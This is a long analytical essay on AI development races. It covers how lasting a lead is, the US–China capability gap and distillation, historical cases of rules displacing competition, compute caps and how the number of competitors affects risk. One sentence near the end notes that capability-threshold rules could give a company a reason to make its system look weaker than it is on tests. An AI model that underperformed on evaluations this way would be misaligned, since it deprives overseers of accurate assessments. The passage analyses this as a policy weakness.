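Accepting more danger to stay a few months ahead makes sense only if being first brings a lasting benefit. A company gains little from racing if rivals soon catch up and take its customers. But if an early lead can become permanent, weak rules won't stop companies from racing. In the first prisoner's dilemma above, a fine has to exceed 2 points before a company does better by holding back when its rival does too. If the lone racer got 50 points instead of 5, the fine would have to exceed 47.

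### What the winner might keep

Being first would be worth the most if AI speeds up AI research, because a company with better models could then improve its next ones faster than its rivals. More computing power would add to this advantage, since it runs both the experiments and the AI systems doing the research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, and that its research might be about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that rate, the gap would keep growing unless the rival copied the results.

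A lead could also bring military strength, as Aschenbrenner expects, or political influence. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they can shape the rules and norms that govern it. A lead could also win customers. A bank that has spent a year fitting one company's model to its records may stay with that company after a rival overtakes it, and the bank's fees help pay for the company's next model.

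In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that countries gain much from getting a technology first. Electricity made Edison rich, but it didn't change the balance of power between countries, and every developed country now has it. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber. America's rivals didn't have it, but their planes were only slightly worse.

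He allows an exception for AI that rapidly improves itself, as Arbel and Tokson do, but like Katzke and Futerman he thinks that prize would come with a serious danger of losing control.

These examples are better evidence about countries than about companies. Edison, Ford and Bill Gates all got rich, and the prospect of that is enough to make a company hurry even if its country gains no lasting advantage. The exception also matters more now than when Alexander wrote, before GPT-5 existed. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note on American technology controls, treats self-improving AI as central to the debate over those controls.

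*‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern, asks what a country would do with a lead of a year or two. Its victory would show other countries that the technology works and start them racing too. The winner could sabotage or bomb their programmes, sell them the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth while they catch up. The United States had a similar choice after 1945, and it was never going to destroy Moscow to keep its nuclear monopoly. The value of a temporary lead depends on what its holder is prepared to do with it. Aschenbrenner proposes that America use some of its lead to work on safety and offer China terms from a position of strength, but it would have to do both before the lead ran out.

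### When a lead feeds itself

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, works out when a lead grows instead of running out. Sytsma, another Rand researcher, models two economies, a leader and a follower. Let *x* be the gap between them in the quality of their AI and *z* the gap in how widely they use it, both on a logarithmic scale. Once any temporary head start is over, and if chips are plentiful, the gaps change at these rates:

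d*x*/d*t* = β*z* − *ax*

d*z*/d*t* = ρ*x* − *bz*

Here *a* and *b* are the rates at which the gaps close by themselves, for instance because the follower copies the leader. β measures how much wider use improves the leader's AI, and ρ measures how much improving the AI widens its use.

The equations have the same form as Richardson's without the grievance terms, but *x* and *z* are two parts of one side's lead, instead of the weapons of two sides. The gaps shrink if *ab* is larger than βρ, and they grow without limit if it is smaller.

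Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.14 a year, so either gap alone would halve in about five years. If β and ρ are 0.1, two equal gaps each shrink by about 4 percent a year. If β and ρ are 0.2, the gaps grow by about 6 percent a year and double in under twelve years, even though the follower copies as fast as before. Sytsma calls this a *deployment flywheel*.

Self-improving AI can make *a* negative, because a better system helps its owner pull further ahead. When *a* is negative, any lead grows, even if the leader learns nothing from wider use.

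A chip shortage can also make a lead permanent. The leader can then use only as much AI as it has hardware for, which seems to hold it back, but its extra income buys more hardware. Let the hardware gap close by itself at rate *c* and grow by μ for each unit of the income gap. If investment adjusts quickly, the lead grows when

βμ > *a*(*c* − μ).

With *a* and *c* at 0.14 and β at 0.1, this happens once μ is above about 0.08.

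Sytsma ran thousands of simulations and found both shrinking and growing leads across wide ranges of parameter values. In the model, a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. It can still delay or avoid a lead that comes from use and investment, but it can do little about one that comes from self-improving AI once the leader is well ahead. A follower that believes this has a strong reason to hurry before it knows which kind of lead it faces.

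The model assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that nobody loses control of it. It also keeps the rates constant. If the follower caught up faster the further it fell behind, a runaway lead would eventually stop growing, but the gap would still be very large. The model also describes leads between whole economies that last for years, whereas companies at the frontier overtake each other within weeks.

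### How long leads last now

The best measure of technical leads is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

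Many of these leads are too narrow to mean much. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads 167 to 164. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 in October, so a revision to one model's score can be as large as the gap between first and second place.

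How far the followers lag is more informative than who is first. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Mantell and Stewart report a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

Commercial leads look larger. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, though their models are only about six and a half months behind. On average, each of the two American companies earns about thirty times as much as each of the Chinese ones. But we can't infer the value of a six-month lead from this gap, because the Chinese companies also give away most of their best models and have far fewer chips.

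By July, however, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese open-weight ones. *Virtual Fireside*, a newsletter discussion of Chinese AI, attributes this to price rather than capability. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the most popular model among users of the programming tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. These customers readily switch models, but switching is easier for them than for the bank.

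A leader also has little time to charge a high price. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Under Gan's assumptions, a seven-week lead over two tied rivals raises a company's chance of winning the prize only from 33 to 36 percent.

### If American companies slowed down

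David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI czar, said America is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". Amodei makes a related argument for pacing within limits. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead".

Both men treat the size of the lead as the amount of time America can lose without falling behind, which is right only if Chinese companies would keep up their present speed. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer ask instead what the gap would be if America slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from America, for example through smuggled chips, espionage and *distillation* (training a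 model on a stronger model's outputs).

A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk estimates how much Chinese companies gain by following American ones closely. It calls this *drafting*, after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. Epoch finds that Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American companies have 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation lets the Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese companies are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely.

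Both figures may be too low. American companies often wait months to release finished models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so the analysis suggests adding about two months to the American lead. Besides distillation, drafting can include buying training data cheaply a few months after the leader paid full price for it.

A rule that only delayed releases by six months would not change the lead between released models. At present, a Chinese company matches an American company's model seven months after its release. If the American company had to wait six more months before release, the Chinese company would start copying six months later and match the model 13 months after the Americans finished it, which is still seven months after release. Much longer delays would reduce the lead, because a Chinese company could match the model unaided 13 or 14 months after the Americans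 finished it. With a delay of a year, the lead would shrink to a month or two.

This calculation assumes that Chinese companies learn only from released models. If they steal a model before its release or find out how it works, the delay slows them less. ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the true gap or even widen it, but that depends heavily on American companies keeping their secrets.

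Limits on training would shorten the lead more. According to ChinaTalk, they would remove a chunk of it but probably not all, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months and every doubling is worth the same, halving American research computing power would shorten the lead by 3.25 months. The result also depends on how much copying helps once the gap is smaller.

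| American research computing power kept | Advantage over China | Lead without copying | Lead if copying recovers half | Lead if copying recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | 0 |

The last column is too pessimistic near the bottom, since a follower that has almost caught up has little left to copy. To pull clearly ahead, Chinese companies would need more research computing power than American companies. On these figures, they would have it only if American companies gave up more than fifteen-sixteenths of theirs, or more than eight-ninths if the American advantage is 9 to 1, as Parrack estimates for the two countries as a whole.

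*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap close to the bottom row of the table. A company could use at most 15 percent of its computing power for capability research, compared with 64 percent in the paper's example of a company today. Larsen and Dean estimate that this would delay an explosion of self-improvement by a year. Losing a year from a lead of 6 or 7 months would put China well ahead, whereas in the table China ends up somewhere between level and about three months behind.

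The table assumes that companies in both countries now put similar shares of their computing power into research, and that the American total keeps growing as fast as China's after the cut. If a rule instead capped the American total at a fixed level while China's kept growing, the lead would shrink every year. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its chips in one project while American companies stayed separate. China may eventually make enough good chips of its own, though Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that only a fifth of the advanced memory one Chinese manufacturer makes is usable. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can make up the difference with cleverer methods, because companies with more chips can try more ideas.

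An American slowdown probably wouldn't give China the lead if it delayed releases by up to about six months or cut training moderately. That outcome becomes more plausible if the cuts are long or very deep, or if American companies can't protect their models from theft. Many proposed safety rules are much milder than any of these delays or cuts. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls it relatively cheap to meet requirements such as publishing a safety policy and testing whether models can help make biological weapons.

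If one American company delayed by six months on its own, its American rivals would probably overtake it long before a Chinese company did. Six months is nearly four times as long as the median model stays on top of Epoch's index. A larger national lead may not make politicians more willing to slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

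### Evidence that would settle the matter

It is unclear whether automated research will widen or narrow the gaps between developers. Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI does more of the research, which favours whoever has the most chips. But tilmanr and Schaeffer count the help that Chinese developers get from using American models as part of China's progress. Rivals may get the same help if companies sell access to their best AI systems for research. A company that keeps those systems to itself could pull away without outsiders noticing, so evaluators would need to compare the models companies use internally as well as the ones they release.

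They would also need to consider the gap in capability, not just the lag in months. If progress became twice as fast, a seven-month lag would mean twice as large a gap in capability.

The value of customers is easier to test. If a company loses the technical lead for six months but keeps its revenue and can still charge more than its rivals, then being first brings a commercial advantage that outlasts the lead.

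Chinese releases in 2027 should help test the drafting estimate. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* says the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because of such safeguards. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests the gap could reach nine months.

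A wider gap would fit the drafting estimate, but it could also result from an American rule that has restricted the computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad since 19 November. Rented chips make up about a third of what these companies can use to train their most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

Comparing companies may help separate the causes. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. If those two fall behind while the rest keep up, the chip rule is the likelier cause. If they all slip by similar amounts, blocked copying becomes a more likely cause. If the gap stays near seven months despite both measures, Chinese progress depends less on America than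 ChinaTalk argues, and an American slowdown would shrink the lead more.

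## Whether limiting one form of competition moves it to another

The American chip rule and the safeguards against distillation block two ways to reach the same goal. A Chinese company may copy other companies' models more if it can no longer rent chips abroad, or look harder for chips if it can no longer copy. People who think the pressure to race outlasts the rules expect any rule to move effort to whatever it still allows.

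How much effort moves to an unrestricted activity depends on how well it can replace the limited one. Suppose an AI company can make progress by using more computing power, *x*, or by finding more efficient methods, *e*, for total progress of *x* + *e*. Another unit of progress is worth 30 minus the total so far. Another unit of either activity costs an amount equal to the number of units of it the company already does. The company does 10 units of each, because the next unit of either would then cost 10 and be worth 10.

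Now a rule caps computing power at 5 units. Another unit of efficiency work is then worth 15 and still costs 10, so the company expands that work to 12.5 units. Total progress falls from 20 to 17.5, since the added efficiency work makes up for half of the 5 units of computing power that the rule removed.

If two activities depend on each other, restricting one can also reduce the other. A company that needs chips to test its new methods will test fewer methods when it has fewer chips. Growth in the unrestricted activity is also easy to mistake for displacement, because that activity may have been growing before the rule. Measuring displacement requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the rule, which is difficult even for the two treaties people cite most.

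### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan all planned large new battleships and battle cruisers. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931), the British Admiralty found that it could not afford to continue the race, but could not safely stop if the others continued. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 resolved this dilemma. The three navies agreed to scrap or cancel 70 of these ships (30 American, 23 British and 17 Japanese) and to cap the total tonnage of the rest.

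The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* explains that the treaty limited each cruiser, destroyer and submarine to 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a navy could have. The American secretary of state had proposed capping these smaller ships in the same proportions as the battleships. Britain and France refused, so the negotiators knew they were leaving this gap.

Navies then competed in cruisers. The treaty allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to eight inches, and soon no navy wanted to build a smaller one. Eight years later in London, governments limited this competition by capping the total tonnage of heavy cruisers and of light cruisers, which carried smaller guns. The 1930 figures below come from EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*.

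| Cap in tons | Battleships and battle cruisers, 1922 | Heavy cruisers, 1930 | Light cruisers, 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 180,000 | 143,500 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 146,800 | 192,200 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 108,400 | 100,450 |

These caps give a rough upper estimate of how much shipbuilding the 1922 treaty shifted to heavy cruisers. The three navies together could have 435,200 tons of them, about as much as twelve battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. Even if the treaty caused all of that building, the cruisers would have replaced the equivalent of twelve big ships, while the navies gave up 70. This comparison somewhat overstates the treaty's effect, since many of the 70 were old ships that would soon have been retired anyway.

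The shift to cruisers was probably smaller than twelve ships' worth, because the navies wanted some of these cruisers anyway. The United States needed large ones to cross the Pacific, and Japan already had plans for its own. Britain asked for 450,000 tons of cruisers during the Washington talks but accepted 339,000 in 1930.

The treaty's effect on spending is harder to judge. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, credits the treaty with stopping the race and cutting expenditure on warships. The navies did spend less than their building plans would have cost. But Congress disliked the American plan before the conference met, and Britain was already cutting its budget, so both governments might have saved much of that money without a treaty.

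### Missiles and warheads

Fifty years later, the United States and the Soviet Union left a similar gap in their interim agreement of May 1972, part of SALT I (the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks). The agreement froze the number of silos for long-range missiles and capped missile tubes on submarines. It did not limit warheads, although one missile could by then carry several, each aimed at a different target.

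The United States kept 1,054 silos. By the mid-1970s, it had replaced the single-warhead missiles in 550 of them with the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads. This raised the number of warheads in those silos from 550 to 1,650. The navy also fitted Poseidon missiles, which carried about ten warheads each, on 31 submarines with 16 tubes apiece, for a total of nearly 5,000 warheads.

People often cite the spread of multiple-warhead missiles under the 1972 SALT I freeze as a clear case of displacement, but the dates cast doubt on this. The United States began deploying Minuteman III in 1970 and Poseidon in 1971, before it signed the agreement. The agreement failed to stop that build-up but did not cause it. The Soviet Union first tested multiple-warhead missiles in 1973, after the freeze, so its warheads are a better example, though it would probably have copied the Americans without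 a treaty.

We also can't tell from the warhead counts whether the two sides spent more in total. American military spending fell in the early 1970s, but mainly because the country was leaving Vietnam. In 1979 the two governments tried to limit warheads too by signing SALT II, which capped the number of missiles with several warheads and how many warheads each could carry. The United States never ratified it.

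### A cap that brings a rival back

A limit can also move effort from one competitor to another. Che and Gale, in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, study two lobbyists who want the same government contract. Whoever spends more gets it, and neither gets his money back. Suppose the contract is worth 10 to the stronger lobbyist and 4 to the weaker one.

If either lobbyist spent a predictable amount, the other could beat it by a penny or save his money, so in equilibrium both vary their spending at random. The stronger lobbyist is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and 4, and spends 2 on average. The weaker one spends nothing 60 percent of the time and otherwise chooses an amount in the same way, so he averages 0.8. Together they spend 2.8 on average.

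Neither lobbyist would do better by spending a different amount. If the weaker one spends *b*, he wins with probability *b*/4. That chance is worth *b* to him, so he breaks even on average. If the stronger one spends *b*, he wins with probability 0.6 + *b*/10. That chance is worth 6 + *b* to him, so his expected gain is 6 whatever he spends.

If each lobbyist's spending is capped at 1.9, the stronger one can no longer deter his rival by threatening to spend 3 or 4. If both spend 1.9, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5 to the stronger lobbyist and 2 to the weaker. Both gain by taking part, though the weaker one gains only 0.1, and either would be sure to lose by spending less than the other. Their total spending is now 3.8.

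In Che and Gale's notation, with prize values *v*₁ and *v*₂ and a cap *m*, the expected total without a cap is

*v*₂(*v*₁ + *v*₂)/(2*v*₁),

or 4 × 14/20 = 2.8. When *m* is below *v*₂/2, the total is 2*m*. Only caps between 1.4 and 2 therefore raise the total in this example.

| Cap | Stronger lobbyist spends | Weaker lobbyist spends | Expected total | Stronger lobbyist wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
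| None | 2 on average | 0.8 on average | 2.8 | 80% |
| 3 | 2 on average | 0.8 on average | 2.8 | 80% |
| 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 50% |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

A cap this low also gives both lobbyists a strong incentive to break it. If each spends 1.9, either could win for certain by secretly spending a penny more, which would be worth 5 more to the stronger lobbyist and 2 more to the weaker one.

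Che and Gale suggest that limits on research spending might likewise raise the total and bring an invention sooner. The worry for AI is that a cap on each company's spending could bring back a company that had given up because it couldn't match the leaders. A third competitor can make this worse. If a third lobbyist values the contract at 3, a cap of 0.95 brings all three in, and they spend 2.85 in total, slightly more than with no cap.

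However, a cap raises total spending only under rather special conditions. The competitors must value the prize differently, and the biggest spender must be certain to win. If the prize values were 10 and 9, only caps between about 4.3 and 4.5 would raise the total, and if they were equal, no cap would. In the standard contest, where a competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the spending, the lobbyists in the earlier example would spend 2.86 in total without a cap and 2.76 with a cap of 1.9. The weaker lobbyist spends a little more under the cap, but not enough to offset the drop in the stronger one's spending.

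Later papers weaken the result further. *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006) finds that if the politician favours one side's policy, tightening a binding cap always lowers expected total spending. According to *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, a lower cap may raise spending in a particular contest, but it always lowers the total expected beforehand. A legislator who doesn't know how much each company values the prize has to judge a cap by that expected total. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation*, however, argues that a mild cap on each lobby makes lobbying more profitable, so more lobbies form and total contributions may rise.

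All of this assumes that nobody can get round the cap. In a comment also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein let lobbyists exceed it at a cost. Che and Gale (2006) report in their reply that such a cap has no effect. Pastine and Pastine describe the same finding for political donations when donors have a second, less efficient way to give. If the politician has no preference between the policies, a limit on direct donations changes neither the outcome nor what lobbying costs.

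Limiting one lobbying channel can reduce lobbyists' influence even if all the money spent there moves to another. If a dollar buys only half as much influence through the second channel, the lobbyists get less influence for the same total spending. Likewise, an AI company that moves its whole budget from a limited activity to a less productive unrestricted one will spend the same amount but make slower progress, which may be all the rule was meant to achieve.

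### More safety, faster research

In Gan's model, three companies divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, and a rule on one use changes how much goes to the others. Gan raises every company's safety share and lets the companies divide the rest as they choose.

| Safety share, imposed on all | Research share when companies race | Catastrophe probability when they race | Catastrophe probability under a common rule on research |
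|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In Gan's model, five times as much computing power for safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by only about 21 percentage points, because the companies also speed up. If they had kept capability research at 50 percent, Gan's formulas imply that the probability would have been about 46 percent. Speeding up cancels roughly a quarter of the safety gain.

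Once safety research has made development safer, a month of delay removes less danger. Developers therefore gain less by waiting, and they speed up. A driver with better brakes may go faster for a similar reason.

The same thing happens if safety research becomes more productive instead of larger. If each month of safety research yielded a quarter more knowledge, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the companies kept their old speed. But they respond by raising capability research to 61 percent of their computing power, which brings the probability back up to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements that Gan tests, this displacement into faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk, so most of the benefit remains.

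Gan probably overstates how much companies would cut back on serving customers. At a safety share of 25 percent, the companies in the model stop serving customers and put everything else into capability research, and they lose nothing by doing so. A real company would lose its revenue long before that point, so it would probably cut research to make room for much of the extra safety work.

Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, audits reduce the danger if they lead to more or better safety work, but each company still gains as much from going faster as it would without them.

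### A weak rule on one company

A rule can also shift safety work from one company to another and reduce the total amount done. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a generalist company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The generalist sets an initial level of safety, which the specialist can then raise. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

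In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies split the revenue equally, each earns half a point for every point of safety. Each therefore adds 0.25, the point beyond which more safety would cost it more than it earns, and the product's safety level is 0.5.

Suppose a regulator now requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, a level it already exceeds. The generalist now knows that the specialist has to reach 0.49 whatever it receives, so it does no safety work. The specialist does all the work and brings the product only to 0.49, which is less safe than it was without the rule. The specialist earns 0.245 and pays 0.240, so it barely stays in business.

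The reduction in safety is small here, but a weaker requirement can reduce it more. With an equal split, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the generalist stop contributing, and the product's safety ends up exactly at the requirement. A requirement just above 0.375 cuts safety by a quarter. Below 0.375, the generalist prefers to keep contributing, so the rule changes nothing.

| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
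|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict requirement for the specialist alone does work, because the generalist has to help or the specialist would drop out. But the generalist helps only enough to keep the specialist in, which leaves the specialist with no profit. When the regulator sets requirements for both, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without any rule. Without a rule, each company wants the other to do more safety work, but neither can trust the other's promise to do it, because each pays the whole cost of its own work and gets half of the revenue.

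Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this simple form where both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak requirement for the specialist lowers safety. They also simulate a version where the companies can improve performance as well as safety. When the regulator limits only the specialist in this version, the generalist works on performance alone and leaves safety to the specialist. This is almost exactly the displacement that critics of AI rules have in mind.

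The model has one generalist, so it leaves out any race between companies at the frontier. It also assumes that customers can see how safe a product is and will pay for that safety. If they can't, the generalist has little reason to do safety work, so there is less of it for a weak rule to discourage.

### Limits on computing power

Many proposals for slowing AI limit the computing power that companies use to train it, because chips are easier to count than research ideas. Under such a limit, companies can still compete to use that power more efficiently. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, the limit becomes half as strict for that company without any change in the law.

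Suppose a rule cuts a company's research computing power to a quarter of what it would have used. Gan assumes that doubling the speed of research at a given level of capability takes four times as much computing power, so the company's research now goes at half speed. If efficiency doubles every year, then after two years the company gets as much out of a quarter of the chips as it once got out of all of them.

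Efficiency that doubles every year weakens a limit on chips meant to keep AI below a fixed level of danger. But the doubling itself isn't displacement, because it would have happened without the rule. A company with all its chips and the same new methods would still progress twice as fast as one under the limit.

Displacement begins if the rule makes companies work harder on efficiency than they otherwise would. If efficiency doubles every nine months instead of every twelve, then after two years a company moves at about 63 percent of the speed it would have had without the rule, instead of 50 percent. At these rates, the extra efficiency would take six years to cancel the rule's effect completely. These rates are only illustrative, but they show that a limit can lose much of its absolute effect and still slow companies considerably.

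Companies may not improve efficiency so much in response to a limit on computing power, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. But a cap on only the largest training run leaves plenty of chips for those tests. A company under such a cap can run thousands of small experiments and then use what it has learned in one permitted run. It can also build a model that reasons for longer when it answers, which shifts computing power from training to use. Larsen and Dean's proposal caps all the computing power a company uses for capability research, so it would cover the experiments as well as the training run.

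Rules that impose duties above a threshold of computing power also give companies a reason to train models just below it. Laufer and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act counts computing operations to decide who is a general-purpose developer. As efficiency improves, models below a fixed threshold become more capable, so the threshold can miss some models as dangerous as those it once covered.

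### Rules that leave less room for displacement

The most direct remedy is to put close substitutes under one limit, as governments did for cruisers in 1930. This is harder when the substitutes are difficult to see. In the 1970s, governments could use satellites to count missile silos but not the warheads inside each missile. Similarly, an inspector can check an AI company's data centre more easily than its researchers' ideas. But a rule doesn't have to cover everything. If the unrestricted options are poor substitutes, companies may switch to them and still progress much more slowly.

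A rule's strictness also matters, because a mild version can do harm where a stricter one helps. The lobbyists' cap raises spending when set at 1.9 but lowers it at 1, and the specialist's requirement lowers safety when set at 0.49 but doubles it at 1. A legislator who starts with a mild rule, planning to tighten it later, could start in the range where it does harm. The danger is smaller if the rule applies to everyone who can do the work, as the requirements for both the generalist and the specialist do.

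A smaller prize gives companies less reason to look for ways around a limit. In the example at the start of this section, the cap on computing power reduced total progress from 20 to 17.5 and pushed the company into more efficiency work. If the value of the first unit of progress fell from 30 to 26.25 instead, total progress would also be 17.5, but the company would do 8.75 units of each activity and have no reason to do more of either.

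Finally, a rule can apply to what an AI system can do, as in OpenAI's November proposal for capability thresholds. A company that reached a threshold with better methods and fewer chips would have to meet the same requirement as one that used a huge data centre. The rule would depend on tests that detect when a system has crossed the threshold, and a company that wanted to avoid the requirement would have a reason to make its system look weaker than it is.

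## Whether the number, closeness and resources of competitors matter

The pressure to race can change without a new law about racing, such as when competitors merge, a new one enters, chips run short, or news emerges that a rival is further ahead than anyone thought. Governments affect all of these through competition policy, subsidies, export controls and disclosure rules, often for reasons that have little to do with the race.

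### More companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work makes disaster less likely but delays AGI. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they put a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

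When the number of companies exceeds what the paper calls the critical market size, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Suppose that reaching it first is worth 100 if all goes well, and that a disaster costs every company 200, whoever causes it. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, the winner can expect 80 − 40, or 40. If extra competition leads companies to neglect safety until the chance is 40 percent, the winner can expect 60 − 80, or −20. Every company would now prefer that nobody built AGI. But a company that loses the race can expect −80, because it faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize. Winning is still 60 better than losing, so they all keep racing.

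In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, Wioletta Dziuda gives the reason: "Because other firms are racing." Her co-author Ethan Bueno de Mesquita adds that this may be why company heads invest billions in AI and also ask for regulation. Fudenberg and Koh mention a different explanation from critics, that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

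*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar result about when to deploy AGI. A catastrophe hurts every player no matter who deploys first, so it doesn't affect when a player chooses to deploy, and even a much larger catastrophe would deter nobody. As in the Rand game, this holds only if one more racer adds little danger. In the example above, each of two equal companies has an expected payoff of −50 when the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If one company could lower that chance to 20 percent by dropping out, its expected payoff would rise to −40, so it would drop out.

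Gan also finds that companies race harder when there are more of them, but assumes that each new company brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. The hurdle is again how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a racing company accepts the delay.

| Companies | Hurdle, percent a month | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
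|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In Gan's model, four companies put everything into capability research except the 5 percent reserved for safety. They race harder than three would, partly because each has one more rival to take the prize from, and partly because Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed is the same however many companies there are. Each of the four creates only a quarter of that danger, so a company that speeds up endangers itself less.

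That assumption is doubtful if every company runs its own dangerous experiments. Gan also considers a case where each company adds a fixed amount of danger, equal to what one of the three companies in the table adds. A fourth company then no longer reduces the danger each of the others creates. It still lowers each company's chance of winning the prize, so each has less to gain by hurrying relative to what it would lose in a catastrophe. By Gan's formula, the hurdle is 7.5 percent with two companies, peaks at about 8.3 percent with three, and falls to 8.0 percent with four and 7.5 percent with five.

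Gan's results suggest that a new competitor can weaken the pressure on each company and still make the race more dangerous. With three companies, each puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Interpolating between the results suggests that with four companies, each would put in roughly 44 percent, but the probability of catastrophe would rise to about 83 percent because there would be four sources of danger.

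Both papers suggest that mergers could make the race safer, as Armstrong and colleagues found in most of their cases. Gan's table probably exaggerates the benefit, though, because going from three companies to two removes one company's chips from the industry. A merged company would have both companies' chips.

Fewer companies may also make it easier for one of them to lead by example. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should respond to a credible commitment to safety by slowing down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a company is worth without it, where *N* is the number of companies. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. The condition always holds with two companies, but with three the prize must be worth more than three times as much, and with four, more than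 eight times.

The kind of newcomer matters too. According to UChicago Harris, a government-sponsored project that put safety ahead of speed could make private companies more careful, even though it would add a competitor.

### When a laggard gives up

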